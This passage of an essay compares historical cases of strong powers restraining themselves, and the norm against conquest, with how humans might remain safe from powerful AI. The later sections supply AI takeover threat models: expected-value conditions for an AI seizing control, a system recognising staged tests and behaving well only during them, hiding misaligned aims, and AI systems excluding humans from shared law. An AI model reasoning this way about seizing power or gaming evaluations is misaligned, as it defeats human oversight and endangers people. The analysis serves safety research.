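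Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Häggström (2026) calls hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days. The same calculation gives 12 to 18 months for the waits that Amodei wants in law. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. By that standard, the proposed law might make a real difference, but Anthropic's own rule would not.

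More time would not by itself give humans a better final position. In the slow version of the bargaining example, the weak side avoided war but received nothing in the last period. Humans would need to use the delay to make AI systems less hostile to their interests or to build ways of enforcing agreements. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful development can do enough, and calls even the safety standards Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate".

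A slowdown also depends on an agreement that each competitor could gain by breaking. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept a longer delay whatever its rivals do. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

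The leading company's motives are also open to doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's plan partly addresses these concerns by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government block a training run. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei would rather base rules on a model's capabilities than cap computing power, because capability-based rules reward companies for making their models safer.

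OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A firm limit could protect humans better than a waiting period. In the bargaining example, peace was possible without any slowdown as long as the weak side's later chance of winning stayed at or above 0.2. But OpenAI's limits would rise as companies showed that their safeguards were good enough, and Parekh notes that the proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That may be too harsh, but a company that both builds the systems and judges the safeguards could easily keep raising the limit.

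## Powers that limited their own expansion

Limits that a stronger neighbour set on itself have protected some weak states for generations, even though nobody could enforce those limits.

Self-restraint is a strong actor's choice not to take what it could, for reasons other than fear of immediate defeat or punishment. Other kinds of inaction look much the same from outside, but the earlier condition for an attack, *pV* − *c* > *s*, helps to tell them apart. A deterred power holds back because the cost *c* is too high or the chance of success *p* is too low. A satisfied power has little use for the prize, so *V* is small. A power that rules indirectly already gets most of what conquest would bring, through tribute or a veto over the weaker actor's decisions, so *s* is large. Self-restraint is clearest when the condition holds and the power still does not attack.

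### Whether great powers stop by choice

Neorealists disagree about whether strong states stop expanding before they have to. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues that no state can be sure what others will want in future, so the safest position is to be the only great power in its region. In his view, even a state that only wants to survive should expand whenever the likely losses are acceptable. It stops once it dominates its region, because oceans make conquering the rest of the world almost impossible. Critics ask why an ocean would satisfy a power that always wants more.

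Defensive realists such as Waltz and Jack Snyder think that expansion often makes a state less safe, because it provokes other states to arm or ally against it. A prudent power therefore stops early. Snyder blames domestic politics for the many empires that kept expanding. Generals, industrialists and colonial lobbies each gain from some part of the expansion, while the burden falls on the whole country. These groups support one another's projects, and together they commit the state to more than it can hold.

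Both schools hold that states stop expanding because stopping benefits them. Neither expects a state to pass up valuable territory that it could take easily and safely, so such refusals are the best evidence of self-restraint.

### Territory the United States refused

American troops captured Mexico City in September 1847, and the United States could probably have annexed the whole country. Instead, under the peace treaty of 1848, it took the thinly populated north, including California, and left Mexico nearly all of its people. A Kentucky newspaper welcomed the new border as "all the territory of value we can get without taking the people".

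Richard Maass argues in *The Picky Eagle* that American leaders usually refused territory because of who lived there. They feared that new voters would support their opponents, and that people they considered alien would spoil the white, English-speaking republic they wanted. Democracy strengthened both fears because Americans expected the inhabitants of annexed land to become citizens eventually. Maass tests this explanation against the simpler theory that states annex territory whenever they would gain more than they lose by taking it, using 23 opportunities for annexation between 1774 and 1898.

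*Roundtable 12-5 on The Picky Eagle* (Goddard, Copeland and colleagues, 2021) includes an exchange between Dale Copeland and Maass about the results. The simpler theory correctly predicts 13 of the 23 decisions, while Maass's fits all of them. Copeland thinks the perfect fit is a warning sign, because Maass's theory includes both material gains and domestic drawbacks, and a scholar who already knows the outcome can give more weight to whichever explains it. They disagree, for example, about why Congress annexed Hawaii in 1898, after racial objections had prevailed for years. About 6,700 whites lived there among 103,000 other people. Maass says supporters persuaded Congress that white Americans would soon dominate the islands, while Copeland gives more weight to the fear that Japan would take them.

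Mexico is Maass's best case. Its army had lost and no European power was about to rescue it, although occupying a country of some seven million people could have led to a long guerrilla war. Canada is a much weaker case. Maass argues that James Madison's government and most of Congress did not want to keep it in the War of 1812, largely because of Quebec's French-speaking Catholics. But the Americans also failed to conquer it. Another reviewer, Bartholomew Sparrow, cites their defeat at Crysler's Farm in 1813, and a third, Joseph Parent, adds that Britain could have sent more troops and raided the American coast. Military failure and deterrence are at least as good an explanation as prejudice for why the United States did not take Canada.

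The United States could have annexed Cuba with little difficulty in 1898, since its forces had just driven Spain out. Maass attributes its restraint to a broad belief in Congress that Cuba's 1.6 million people were unfit for citizenship. Sparrow credits public sympathy for Cuban independence, to which Congress had committed itself before the war. Racism was widespread, but both motives could easily have contributed.

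The United States also gave up less than it seemed to. From 1901 it claimed a right to intervene in Cuba, and it sent troops back in 1906, which made Cuba something close to a client state. At a forum with Maass (2020), the security scholar Patrick Porter pointed out that a state can have an empire without annexing anything. The United States kept Puerto Rico and the Philippines as colonies with no promise of statehood. A costly war against Filipino resistance then discouraged American leaders from acquiring more colonies, as defensive realists would expect.

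The prejudice that spared Mexico did not protect Native nations, because Americans expected settlers to outnumber them. An actor that does not want a people inside its society can leave them outside it or drive them off their land, and large populations are harder to drive off. The U.S. border with Mexico has hardly moved since the 1850s. But Greenland has fewer than 60,000 inhabitants, so by Maass's reasoning American leaders might still want it, and President Trump said repeatedly in 2025 that the United States should have it.

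### China and Korea

The political scientist David Kang describes a much longer peace in the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*. The Yalu River has formed the border between China and Korea since 1034. Under what historians call the tribute system, Korea accepted a lower rank than China and in return largely ran its own affairs. The Chinese emperor formally recognized each new Korean king, and Korean envoys regularly took gifts to Beijing. Kang counts only one war among China, Korea and Japan in more than six centuries. It began when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, and Ming China helped defeat the invasion. China fought far more often with the nomadic peoples to its north and west. Kang attributes the difference mainly to the Confucian ideas and institutions that China shared with Korea but not with the nomads.

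*Comforting Fictions* (2016) describes a harsher relationship. The early Ming court demanded so much gold and silver that Koreans melted down Buddhist icons, and it took boys as eunuchs and girls for the imperial harem. The Manchus, who founded China's next dynasty, the Qing, invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636. They forced its king to prostrate himself before their ruler and carried off thousands of prisoners. Kang does not count these invasions, presumably because the Manchus did not yet rule China. Korea later came closest to Kang's ideal under the Qing, whom educated Koreans despised as barbarians, so admiration for China's rulers can hardly have been the main reason for the peace.

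*Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) attributes the hierarchy mainly to China's power. Between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, when the region's great powers were evenly matched, they dealt with one another as equals. Kang concedes part of this argument in ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars*, where he agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that the shared understanding depended on China's lasting superiority.

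The Qing declined to annex Korea after defeating it in 1637, when annexation would have tied down troops they needed against the Ming. A century later they were strong enough to annex it, and their armies were conquering Xinjiang, where they destroyed the Zunghar Mongols. But the Zunghars were military rivals, whereas Korea sent tribute every year and caused little trouble. Indirect rule therefore explains Korea's survival better than self-restraint does. Shared culture probably helped, because its rituals gave Korea an easy way to show that it was no threat, in terms that Chinese officials understood. Vietnam also gave Chinese rulers a warning against annexation, since the Ming had annexed it in 1407 and withdrawn twenty years later after a long revolt.

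Korea's arrangement with the Qing lasted almost two and a half centuries, until foreign rivals arrived. In 1882 the Qing sent 3,000 troops to put down a mutiny in Seoul, and Chinese soldiers occupied the city for three years. Chinese merchants gained legal privileges like those Western powers were demanding for their own merchants. Japan defeated China in 1895, made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. By then Korea got little protection from China's willingness to leave it alone, because China was no longer the strongest power in the region.

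### Rome's client kings

Rome also left many beaten or frightened kingdoms under their own rulers. These client kings governed at home, followed Rome's foreign policy and supplied troops when Rome asked. By leaving them in place, Rome gave up direct taxation but avoided paying for garrisons and officials. Herod ruled Judaea on these terms from 37 to 4 BC.

Rome often took direct control when a client king died or his heir proved troublesome. It annexed Judaea in AD 6 after Herod's son lost the support of his subjects. When the king of Cappadocia, in what is now Turkey, died in AD 17, the emperor Tiberius made the kingdom a province and used its revenues to halve a sales tax. In Britain, the king of the Iceni tried to protect his family by leaving part of his kingdom to the emperor Nero. Roman officials seized all of it, and his widow, Boudica, led a revolt that killed tens of thousands of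 people. Rome annexed the Nabataean kingdom, in and around modern Jordan, in AD 106. By then it had absorbed most of its client kingdoms, though a few remote ones, such as the Bosporan kingdom on the Black Sea, lasted much longer.

Cost explains this record well. Rome ruled through kings where they were cheaper than governors, and replaced them when direct rule looked easier or more profitable. Many client kings had done nothing to provoke the change. Rome had made its bargain with an individual king, and his successor could not count on inheriting it.

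### The United States after 1945

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had troops across western Europe and Japan. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that it used this position to build institutions that limited its own freedom of action. A power at its peak expects to decline, so it has reason to give up some immediate gains for an order that others will still support once it is weaker. Weaker states accept its leadership because the institutions give them a voice and make it harder for the leader to dominate or abandon them. An open, democratic government makes the leader's commitment to restraint easier to believe because foreigners can see how it reaches decisions and can lobby it.

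Randall Schweller objected in a 2001 review essay that the Soviet threat explains the same behaviour more simply. In his account, the United States treated its allies well because it needed them against a rival, and the allies had no better alternative. Schweller also doubted that institutions could restrain a power strong enough to ignore them.

Parts of the American record support each view. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American forces to leave, which they did within about a year. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet troops invaded. Both superpowers faced a dangerous rival, so the rivalry alone cannot explain the difference. Ikenberry's view also more easily explains why NATO outlived the Soviet Union. But in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without UN Security Council approval. When Iraq's parliament asked American troops to leave in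 2020, Porter recalls, the State Department refused to discuss a withdrawal. American restraint has protected rich, democratic allies much better than it has protected weak states elsewhere.

### Goals that might hold an AI system back

An AI system might leave humans alone because it wanted very little, much as the Qing court was content with tribute from Korea. But by Mearsheimer's argument, an actor that wants only to keep what it has may still seek power to protect it. Suppose an AI cares only about running one data centre undisturbed for a century, and thinks that an attempt to take control would secure this with probability 0.97. It will make the attempt if it puts its chances under human rule at 0.95, but not if it puts them at 0.99. Modest goals would therefore restrain an AI only if humans could make its small share very secure.

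An AI might also hold back because it disliked risk. Let *s* be the share of the world's resources it has in peacetime, and suppose it values any share *x* at *x*^*a*. If *a* is 1, doubling its share doubles the value. The closer *a* is to 0, the less each further gain adds and the less willing it is to gamble. If a failed bid for everything would leave it with nothing, it attempts one only if its chance of success *q* satisfies

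*q* > *s*^*a*.

With 1 per cent of resources and an *a* of 1, the AI would gamble on any chance of success above 1 per cent. With an *a* of 0.1, it would need a chance above about 63 per cent. If humans also let it have 10 per cent of resources, the threshold would rise to about 79 per cent.

Caution of this kind resembles the prudence that defensive realists recommend. It makes deterrence more effective, but it does not protect against an AI that is certain to win, because *s*^*a* is below 1 whenever *s* is. It could also make an attack more likely if the AI thought that humans were likely to shut it down, because waiting would then be a gamble too and attacking might look safer.

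Trained values could restrain an AI that had no reason to fear defeat. If it cared enough about people's lives and freedom, it would leave people alone even when it could easily take everything. The United States' decision not to annex all of Mexico is a partial precedent, because American leaders gave up a profitable conquest that conflicted with their idea of what their country should be. Their values protected Mexicans only by accident, whereas developers would be deliberately trying to instil concern for people.

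No weak state has ever been able to shape a neighbour's values before that neighbour became strong, so Korea had to rely on persuasion. In a passage that ChinaTalk's interviewer reads to Kang, a historian argues that Korean envoys praised China as a moral empire to convince its emperors that a proper ruler would leave Korea in peace. AI developers can do much more than flatter, because they choose what a system learns from and which behaviour they reward. But they cannot yet control the result precisely, and a system's scruples can give way under pressure, as one agent's did in the Hugging Face incident. A system could also care about human welfare but too little about human freedom, and overrule people for what it thought was their own good.

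Even a reliably restrained AI would not be enough to keep humans safe if another system overtook it, as Japan overtook China. The restrained AI would also have to be strong enough to protect humans from less restrained systems, and willing to do so without taking control itself.

### Proving restraint to the weak

A strong actor that intends to hold back may still frighten weaker ones into attacking first. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could prevent such an attack if its rivals feared that powerful AI would let it end their independence. They identify two obstacles. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or because the same leaders become more ambitious as their power grows.

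Spending money to prove good intentions is unlikely to work. If avoiding a rival's attack is worth 40 to a restrained government, it might be worth 100 to an aggressive one, which also expects to conquer the rival later. Both would pay up to 40 for a gesture that reassured the rival, and only the aggressive one would pay more, so the rival could not infer good intentions from an expensive gesture. Public promises are somewhat better because breaking them would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant state might not care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy.

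Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, while the host kept the ability to seize or destroy them. A deposit worth 80 would outweigh a gain of 60 from conquest, but not a gain of 600. A sufficiently powerful state might also retake the chips before the host could act.

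The strongest assurance would remove the ability to attack. The United States could build AI systems that refused to help with conquest, or weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to check that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. Since AI helps to build its successors, each system would also have to refuse to build a replacement without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this could make mistakes permanent, because people might lose the ability to correct a system's goals.

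Reassuring rivals is easier if they are uncertain about American power as well as American intentions. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could make any state dominant, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then attack. The overall chance of an American attack is 10 per cent. If the rival would strike first only at 8 per cent or more, lowering the 40 per cent to 30 would keep the peace, because the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

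An AI system trying to reassure humans would face both obstacles. Years of good behaviour would prove little, since a misaligned system could be hiding its aims, and retraining could change a system's values without anyone intending it. Developers can, however, give an AI thousands of staged opportunities to seize power, which a rival government cannot do with American leaders. A capable system might still recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

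AI systems also start out with something to lose by attacking humans, because people own the chips the systems run on. That would deter an attack only while the systems could not run elsewhere.

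## Rules against conquest and whom they protect

Korea depended on the choices of one neighbour, and those choices stopped mattering once Japan became stronger. A rule shared by all states could protect weak ones more reliably, because many states might defend it at once. The norm against conquest, also called the territorial integrity norm, forbids states to take one another's territory by force. Scholars disagree about how much conquest it has prevented since 1945, and similar rules in the nineteenth century left most of the world's peoples unprotected.

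### From the right of conquest to the UN Charter

Until the early twentieth century, a state that conquered territory could usually claim legal title to it. Lawyers called this the right of conquest, and some defended it as a way to settle who owned land after a war. The new republics of Latin America had good reason to dislike this right, because Spain might try to reconquer them. In 1826 several of them signed treaties in Panama guaranteeing one another's territory.

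The American president Woodrow Wilson widened support for the idea at the end of the First World War by proposing to guarantee the independence and territory of large and small states alike. Fazal points out that Wilson supported independence for the Poles but ignored appeals from Egyptians and Indians, and that the United States had by then finished its own conquests. The League of Nations adopted a version of the rule in 1919. It did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia, a League member, in 1935–36, and Britain recognised the conquest in 1938.

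The United Nations Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity. Many former colonies became strong supporters of the rule. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders Europeans had drawn, because almost all of them ruled peoples who also lived in neighboring states, and any of them could have lost land if borders had been opened to dispute.

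### Why a strong state might obey

Fazal gives several reasons why states respect the norm against conquest. Some do not want more territory. Some are so used to the norm that they never seriously consider breaking it. Others want to avoid the wars that territorial disputes often cause, or fear punishment. A state that does not want more territory would behave the same way without the norm, so its restraint is not evidence that the norm works.

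Punishment can lower the left side of the earlier condition for an attack, *pV* − *c* > *s*. Weapons for the victim lower the attacker's chance of success, *p*, and sanctions raise the cost, *c*. Other states can lower the value of the prize, *V*, by refusing to recognise the conquest. In the example with a prize worth 100, a 0.9 chance of taking it and a cost of 20, an attack yielded 70 and peace yielded 60. If non-recognition cuts the prize to 85, the same attack yields 56.5 and peace holds. Northern Cyprus, which Turkish troops have held since 1974, shows how non-recognition can reduce the value of a conquest. Only Turkey recognises it as a state, and it cannot trade directly with the European Union.

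Kuwait is the clearest case of enforcement. Iraq invaded in August 1990 and announced that Kuwait was now an Iraqi province. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early in 1991. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kuwait's oil gave rich countries another reason to act. East Timor received much less help. Indonesia invaded it in December 1975, nine days after it declared independence from Portugal, when only a few states had recognised it. The Security Council told Indonesia to withdraw, but no country sent troops. The occupation lasted 24 years and led to at least 100,000 deaths.

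### What happened to conquest after 1945

*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) makes the best-known case that the rule changed how states behave, and *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) reviews the numbers. By Zacher's count, territory changed hands in 27 per cent of the relevant conflicts between 1951 and 2000, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in earlier half-centuries. The steep fall in violent state deaths after 1945 also supports Zacher's case. Fazal attributes that fall to a norm that the United States backed with its power.

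Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected new data on conquest attempts, including failed ones, and reached a different conclusion. Applying the same coding rules to every period raised the post-war figure in Zacher's comparison from 27 to 59 per cent. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but seizures of small areas continued. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises, extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024.

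Most recent attempts at conquest use a strategy called the fait accompli. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains it with an armed thief who wants a rich man's wallet. The thief could shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. In a fait accompli, the thief grabs the wallet and bets that the man will not fight to get it back. Russia made the same bet when it took Crimea in 2014.

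States attempting conquest have increasingly chosen less risky targets. Uninhabited places made up 28 per cent of attempted conquests before 1980 and 60 per cent afterwards, while places without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 per cent. Islands are especially tempting targets. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36 cases.

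Altman concludes that states are avoiding aggression likely to start a war, and that they object much less to changing borders by force. The disagreement with Zacher and Fazal matters little to a small state concerned only with its near-term survival, since all three find that conquest of entire states became rare. It matters more for judging what would bring such conquests back. If fear of war was the main reason they became rare, an actor that could take over a whole country without risking a war would have little reason to hold back.

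Small seizures can also lead to fighting, even between countries with nuclear weapons, as when China and the Soviet Union fought over a river island in 1969 and India and Pakistan fought over mountain posts in Kashmir in 1999. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the value of the land or the ethnicity of its people explains few of these seizures since 1945. They suspect that many began with military officers who wanted to advance their careers by being seen to take territory. A rule that serves a country's interests may do little to restrain an officer who gains personally from breaking it.

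O'Mahoney argues that the main change was in attitudes to war itself, which governments no longer accept as a way of settling disputes. This would explain several trends that a rule about borders does not. States declared war in about 65 per cent of nineteenth-century wars but in at most 9 per cent of those after 1945. More than 70 per cent of wars between states ended with a peace treaty before 1950, and only 15 per cent have since. Governments now call their wars something else, as Russia did with its "special military operation", and hold referendums in the land they take. Other governments often refuse to accept the result. O'Mahoney found 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which states considered refusing to recognise gains made by force, and in ten of them the refusal lasted.

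This account fits the evidence better than a simple ban on moving borders. Its weakness is that it is hard to refute, because it is consistent with states obeying a rule, disguising a violation or switching to a different rule. The non-recognition cases are its best support, because governments that refuse to recognise a conquest often give up trade or good relations with the conqueror.

Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, tried to measure the rule's effect using treaties signed over two centuries. General guarantees of territory were associated with less conflict, but treaties that banned only taking territory by force were associated with more. This may be because such treaties backfire, or because states with dangerous neighbours are the most eager to sign them. Pressure from other states that had accepted the norm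 had the strongest effects, and a treaty's direct effect on its signatories was weaker.

### States in the developing world

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the norm comes from Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, which finds that sovereign states in the developing world were no less likely to die after 1945 than before. Death did become less likely for territorial contenders, the unrecognised governments that the norm was never meant to cover. Earlier studies found that state death declined after 1945, but Lemke attributes this to their inclusion of rich countries, because the decline disappears when those countries are excluded.

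This result weakens the claim that the norm protected weak states everywhere, but it does not show that the norm failed. Lemke also counts revolutions and internal collapses as state deaths, which a rule against foreign conquest would not prevent. Counting only foreign takeovers would test the norm more directly, although there might be too few among these states to reveal much.

The rule may even have made some states more likely to collapse. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that leaders of weak states no longer had to defend their borders because the borders were already secure. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours from taking land, so he could concentrate on enriching himself. The rule did nothing to protect Zaireans from him. Governments with weak armies would also struggle to recover territory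 from rebels, which might help explain why territorial contenders lasted longer after 1945.

### Other reasons for the decline

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz divides the explanations for the fall in conquest into two groups. The economic and technological explanations are that territory matters less to rich economies than it once did, that trade and investment are cheaper than occupation, and that modern wars, especially nuclear ones, could do far more damage than any province is worth. The political explanations are the norm against conquest, American leadership, open trade and the spread of democracy. If the first group is right, conquest should stay rare even if governments stop defending the norm. There is more to worry about if the decline depends on the four political supports, because all of them are under strain.

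Dates alone cannot show how much the UN Charter, the atomic bomb and American predominance each mattered, because all three arrived in 1945 and we have no case to compare in which only one of them did. The three also reinforced one another. American strength made the norm against conquest easier to enforce, and the norm helped the United States gather allies against Iraq.

Schultz is fairly optimistic because most borders are no longer in dispute. He estimates that in 2025, 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their latest one at least twenty years earlier. Another 6 per cent had settled a dispute more recently. Seven per cent had an open dispute in which neither side had used or threatened force for two decades, and the remaining 7 per cent, or 24 pairs, had disputes that involved force or threats of force in that time.

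After twenty years of peace, new border disputes are extremely rare. People on both sides come to know whose police and tax collectors they must deal with, and businesses invest on the assumption that the border will stay where it is. These local habits can outlast trouble elsewhere. Schultz finds that no settled border in Latin America was disputed again during the Second World War. But a quiet border does not always mean that both sides have accepted it. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994 and again in 1997, and an observer in 2010 could easily have thought that Russia had accepted them for good.

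### Ukraine and Greenland

The Jerusalem Post reported that, by Russian estimates, Russia controlled all of Crimea, about 90 per cent of the Donbas and 75 per cent of two other Ukrainian regions by the end of 2025. Under an early American peace plan, Washington would have recognised Crimea and the Donbas as Russian. European governments objected. On 24 December, President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed that a later draft no longer included recognition of Russian control of the occupied land, according to IntelliNews' *Ukraine deal comes closer*.

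When talks in Geneva stalled in February 2026, Russia was still demanding recognition and Ukraine's withdrawal from four regions, according to an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported in Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026). Russia also wanted Ukraine to be neutral, nearly disarmed and under a different government, which would make Ukraine a client state at best. Puri (2025), in *The Donbas region remains an intractable issue in talks*, advised Europeans to prepare for a long occupation.

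Russia's insistence on recognition is evidence that the norm still has some force. If only military control mattered, a government that already held most of the land would not need to bargain over its legal status. But the norm did not prevent the invasion, and foreign weapons and Ukrainian resistance have done far more than legal arguments to keep most of the country out of Russian hands. No outside state has fought Russia directly the way the coalition fought Iraq, mainly because Russia has nuclear weapons. Fazal thinks defending the norm would not be worth a nuclear war, and that accepting a small conquest may do the norm more lasting harm than firmly rejecting a large one.

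Greenland tests the rule differently because the country threatening to take it is the one that did most to enforce the rule. The Conversation's *How Trump's Greenland threats amount to an implicit rejection* (2026) describes how President Trump backed away in January 2026 from threats to seize the island by force but kept insisting that the United States should own it. A discussion broadcast by KQED left it unclear what the two sides had agreed or what it would mean for Greenland. Denmark could not have defended the island against the United States, but it had allies whose cooperation Washington valued, so it is hard to tell whether the norm or the prospect of breaking up NATO did more to end the threat.

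Taiwan could present a harder case than either. It governs about 23 million people, but only about a dozen states recognise it, and China claims an invasion would be an internal matter. Governments that wanted to stay out of such a war would have a legal excuse they lacked when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

### Treaties without embassies

Britain used a similar distinction in India. It signed treaties with local states but opened no embassies, the pattern that Fazal linked to a higher risk of state death. Many Indian rulers thought a treaty meant that Britain recognised them as independent. Britain apparently saw the treaties as useful agreements that created no lasting obligation to leave those rulers in power.

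In 1832, for example, Britain and the rulers of Sindh, in what is now Pakistan, promised not to covet each other's possessions. The treaty opened the River Indus to merchants but barred military supplies. Six years later, Britain sent an army through Sindh on its way to Afghanistan, and in 1843 it annexed Sindh. In Nagpur, in central India, Britain kept an official at court, called a Resident, who supervised the ruler much more closely than an ambassador would have. When the ruler died in 1853 without a son, Britain refused to accept an adopted heir and took the kingdom.

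It is hard to know how much an embassy would have helped. Britain opened missions in states it already considered too strong or too well connected to annex, so those states may have been safer anyway. Ethiopia had foreign embassies and a seat in the League of Nations when Italy conquered it. Recognition probably gave a state's friends a better argument for helping it, but this was useful only if they were willing to act.

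### The etiquette of thieves

European empires were much more careful with one another's possessions. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that between 1815 and 1914 no European state conquered territory from another's formally established colonies. By one count Goettlich uses, European states fought eighteen wars within Europe during that century and none between their empires overseas. In the previous century, competition for colonies had accounted for 14 per cent of wars between Europeans.

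Goettlich explains this mainly by law and shared ideas. After defeating Napoleon, the great powers expected one another to justify any territorial change. Within Europe, national movements often provided the justification, as when Italians fought Austria to create a single Italian state. But no such movement gave France a claim to a British colony in Africa. Europeans also thought of themselves as a community of "civilised" nations with a duty to bring order and trade to everyone else. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that nothing a civilised state did to a "barbarous people" could break the law of nations.

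The empires also had a practical reason to keep peace with one another, because small numbers of Europeans ruled large and sometimes rebellious populations. When war began in 1914, many colonial officials and settlers in Africa tried to stay out of it. The two main ports of German East Africa had no coastal defences, and the Belgian government told its colonial forces not to attack neighbouring German colonies even while Germany was invading Belgium. A newspaper in British Kenya urged settlers on both sides to remain neutral and "continue to carry the white man's burden". These efforts failed, largely because the British government wanted to fight.

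Power explains part of this record too. Britain had the strongest navy for most of the century, so its rivals would have struggled to capture or hold its overseas colonies. In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and met a much larger force under British command. France was badly outnumbered there and weaker at sea, and it withdrew after a few weeks. The same year, the United States, which was outside the European club, took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain. But military strength does not explain why Britain left Portugal its large African colonies, which Portugal could not have defended alone. Britain did force Portugal in 1890 to give up its claim to the land between those colonies, but Portugal had barely occupied it.

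Goettlich's evidence suggests that strong actors can follow rules among themselves while plundering weaker ones. European governments respected the borders between their African colonies but used extreme violence against the people on both sides. They could do both because breaking promises to Africans did not make Europeans doubt one another's promises.

### Law shared by humans and AI systems

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a system of law with them. AI systems would need property rights and contracts to deal with one another. If humans held property under the same law, a system that robbed them would be attacking the law that protected its own wealth. He has also compared humans in such a future to retired people, who can't work much or fight well. Younger workers could take their savings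 by force but don't, and the law that protects those savings also protects everyone else's.

AI systems could, however, keep the law among themselves and exclude humans from it, as European empires followed rules with one another while conquering other peoples. Workers also gain from a rule that protects the old because they expect to grow old themselves. AI systems lack that reason to protect humans, since they don't expect to become human.

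A simple condition helps to show what the disagreement turns on. Let *G* be what an AI system would gain by taking human property, let *L* be what it would lose if other AI systems stopped trusting it, and let *m* be the probability that robbing humans would cost it that trust. Leaving aside any punishment by humans, it keeps the law if

*mL* > *G*.

If *G* is 30 and *L* is 200, *m* must be above 0.15. Hanson's argument assumes that *m* is fairly high, while the reply assumes that it is close to zero. When Britain annexed Punjab, France had no more reason than before to fear for Algeria, so *m* was very low. AI systems could tell humans from AI systems at least as easily as Europeans could tell Europeans from Indians.

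Humans could try to make it harder to draw a line between their property and that of AI systems. If AI systems and people owned shares in the same companies, recorded in the same registers, nobody could cancel the human shares without casting doubt on the rest. Weaker AI systems might also oppose robbing humans because they feared being next. Small states have defended the norm against conquest for much the same reason. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, told the Security Council in February 2022 that African states had accepted borders they disliked for the sake of peace. But weaker AI systems might be satisfied with a rule that protected only AI systems, which would be just as useful to them and less of a burden.

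Sharing courts with the strong does not guarantee the weak equal treatment in them. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government, which kept down the price they could get and made settlers' titles more secure. In 1832 the Cherokee won a case against Georgia in the same court, but neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson was willing to protect them. The ruling did not save the Cherokee from removal, and neither their removal nor the 1823 decision destabilized American property law.

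Humans have one advantage that the Cherokee lacked, because the first law AI systems encounter will be human law. To own or trade anything, AI systems will at first need human courts, banks and registers. The East India Company, the British trading firm that conquered much of India, was in a similar position in 1765, when it took over tax collection in Bengal under a grant from the Mughal emperor. Indians still respected the emperor's authority, although his army was no longer a threat. The Company issued coins in his name until 1835. By then it had its own courts, officials and army, and needed his authority much less. After the rebellion of 1857, the British put the last emperor on trial and exiled him to Burma.

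AI systems might stop needing human law much faster. They could enforce some agreements by inspecting one another's code or by using software that releases payment automatically. They would have the most reason to uphold human courts while they owned buildings, power stations and other physical property that people could seize.

A rule against open conquest would also allow less visible kinds of control. Since 1945 strong states have often replaced a neighbour's government without changing its borders, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary. AI systems could likewise keep every human title deed valid while deciding who governed. They could also agree not to interfere in one another's territories, leaving each system free to treat the people in its own territory as it liked. Those people would have little protection from the system that ruled them, as Zaireans had little from Mobutu.

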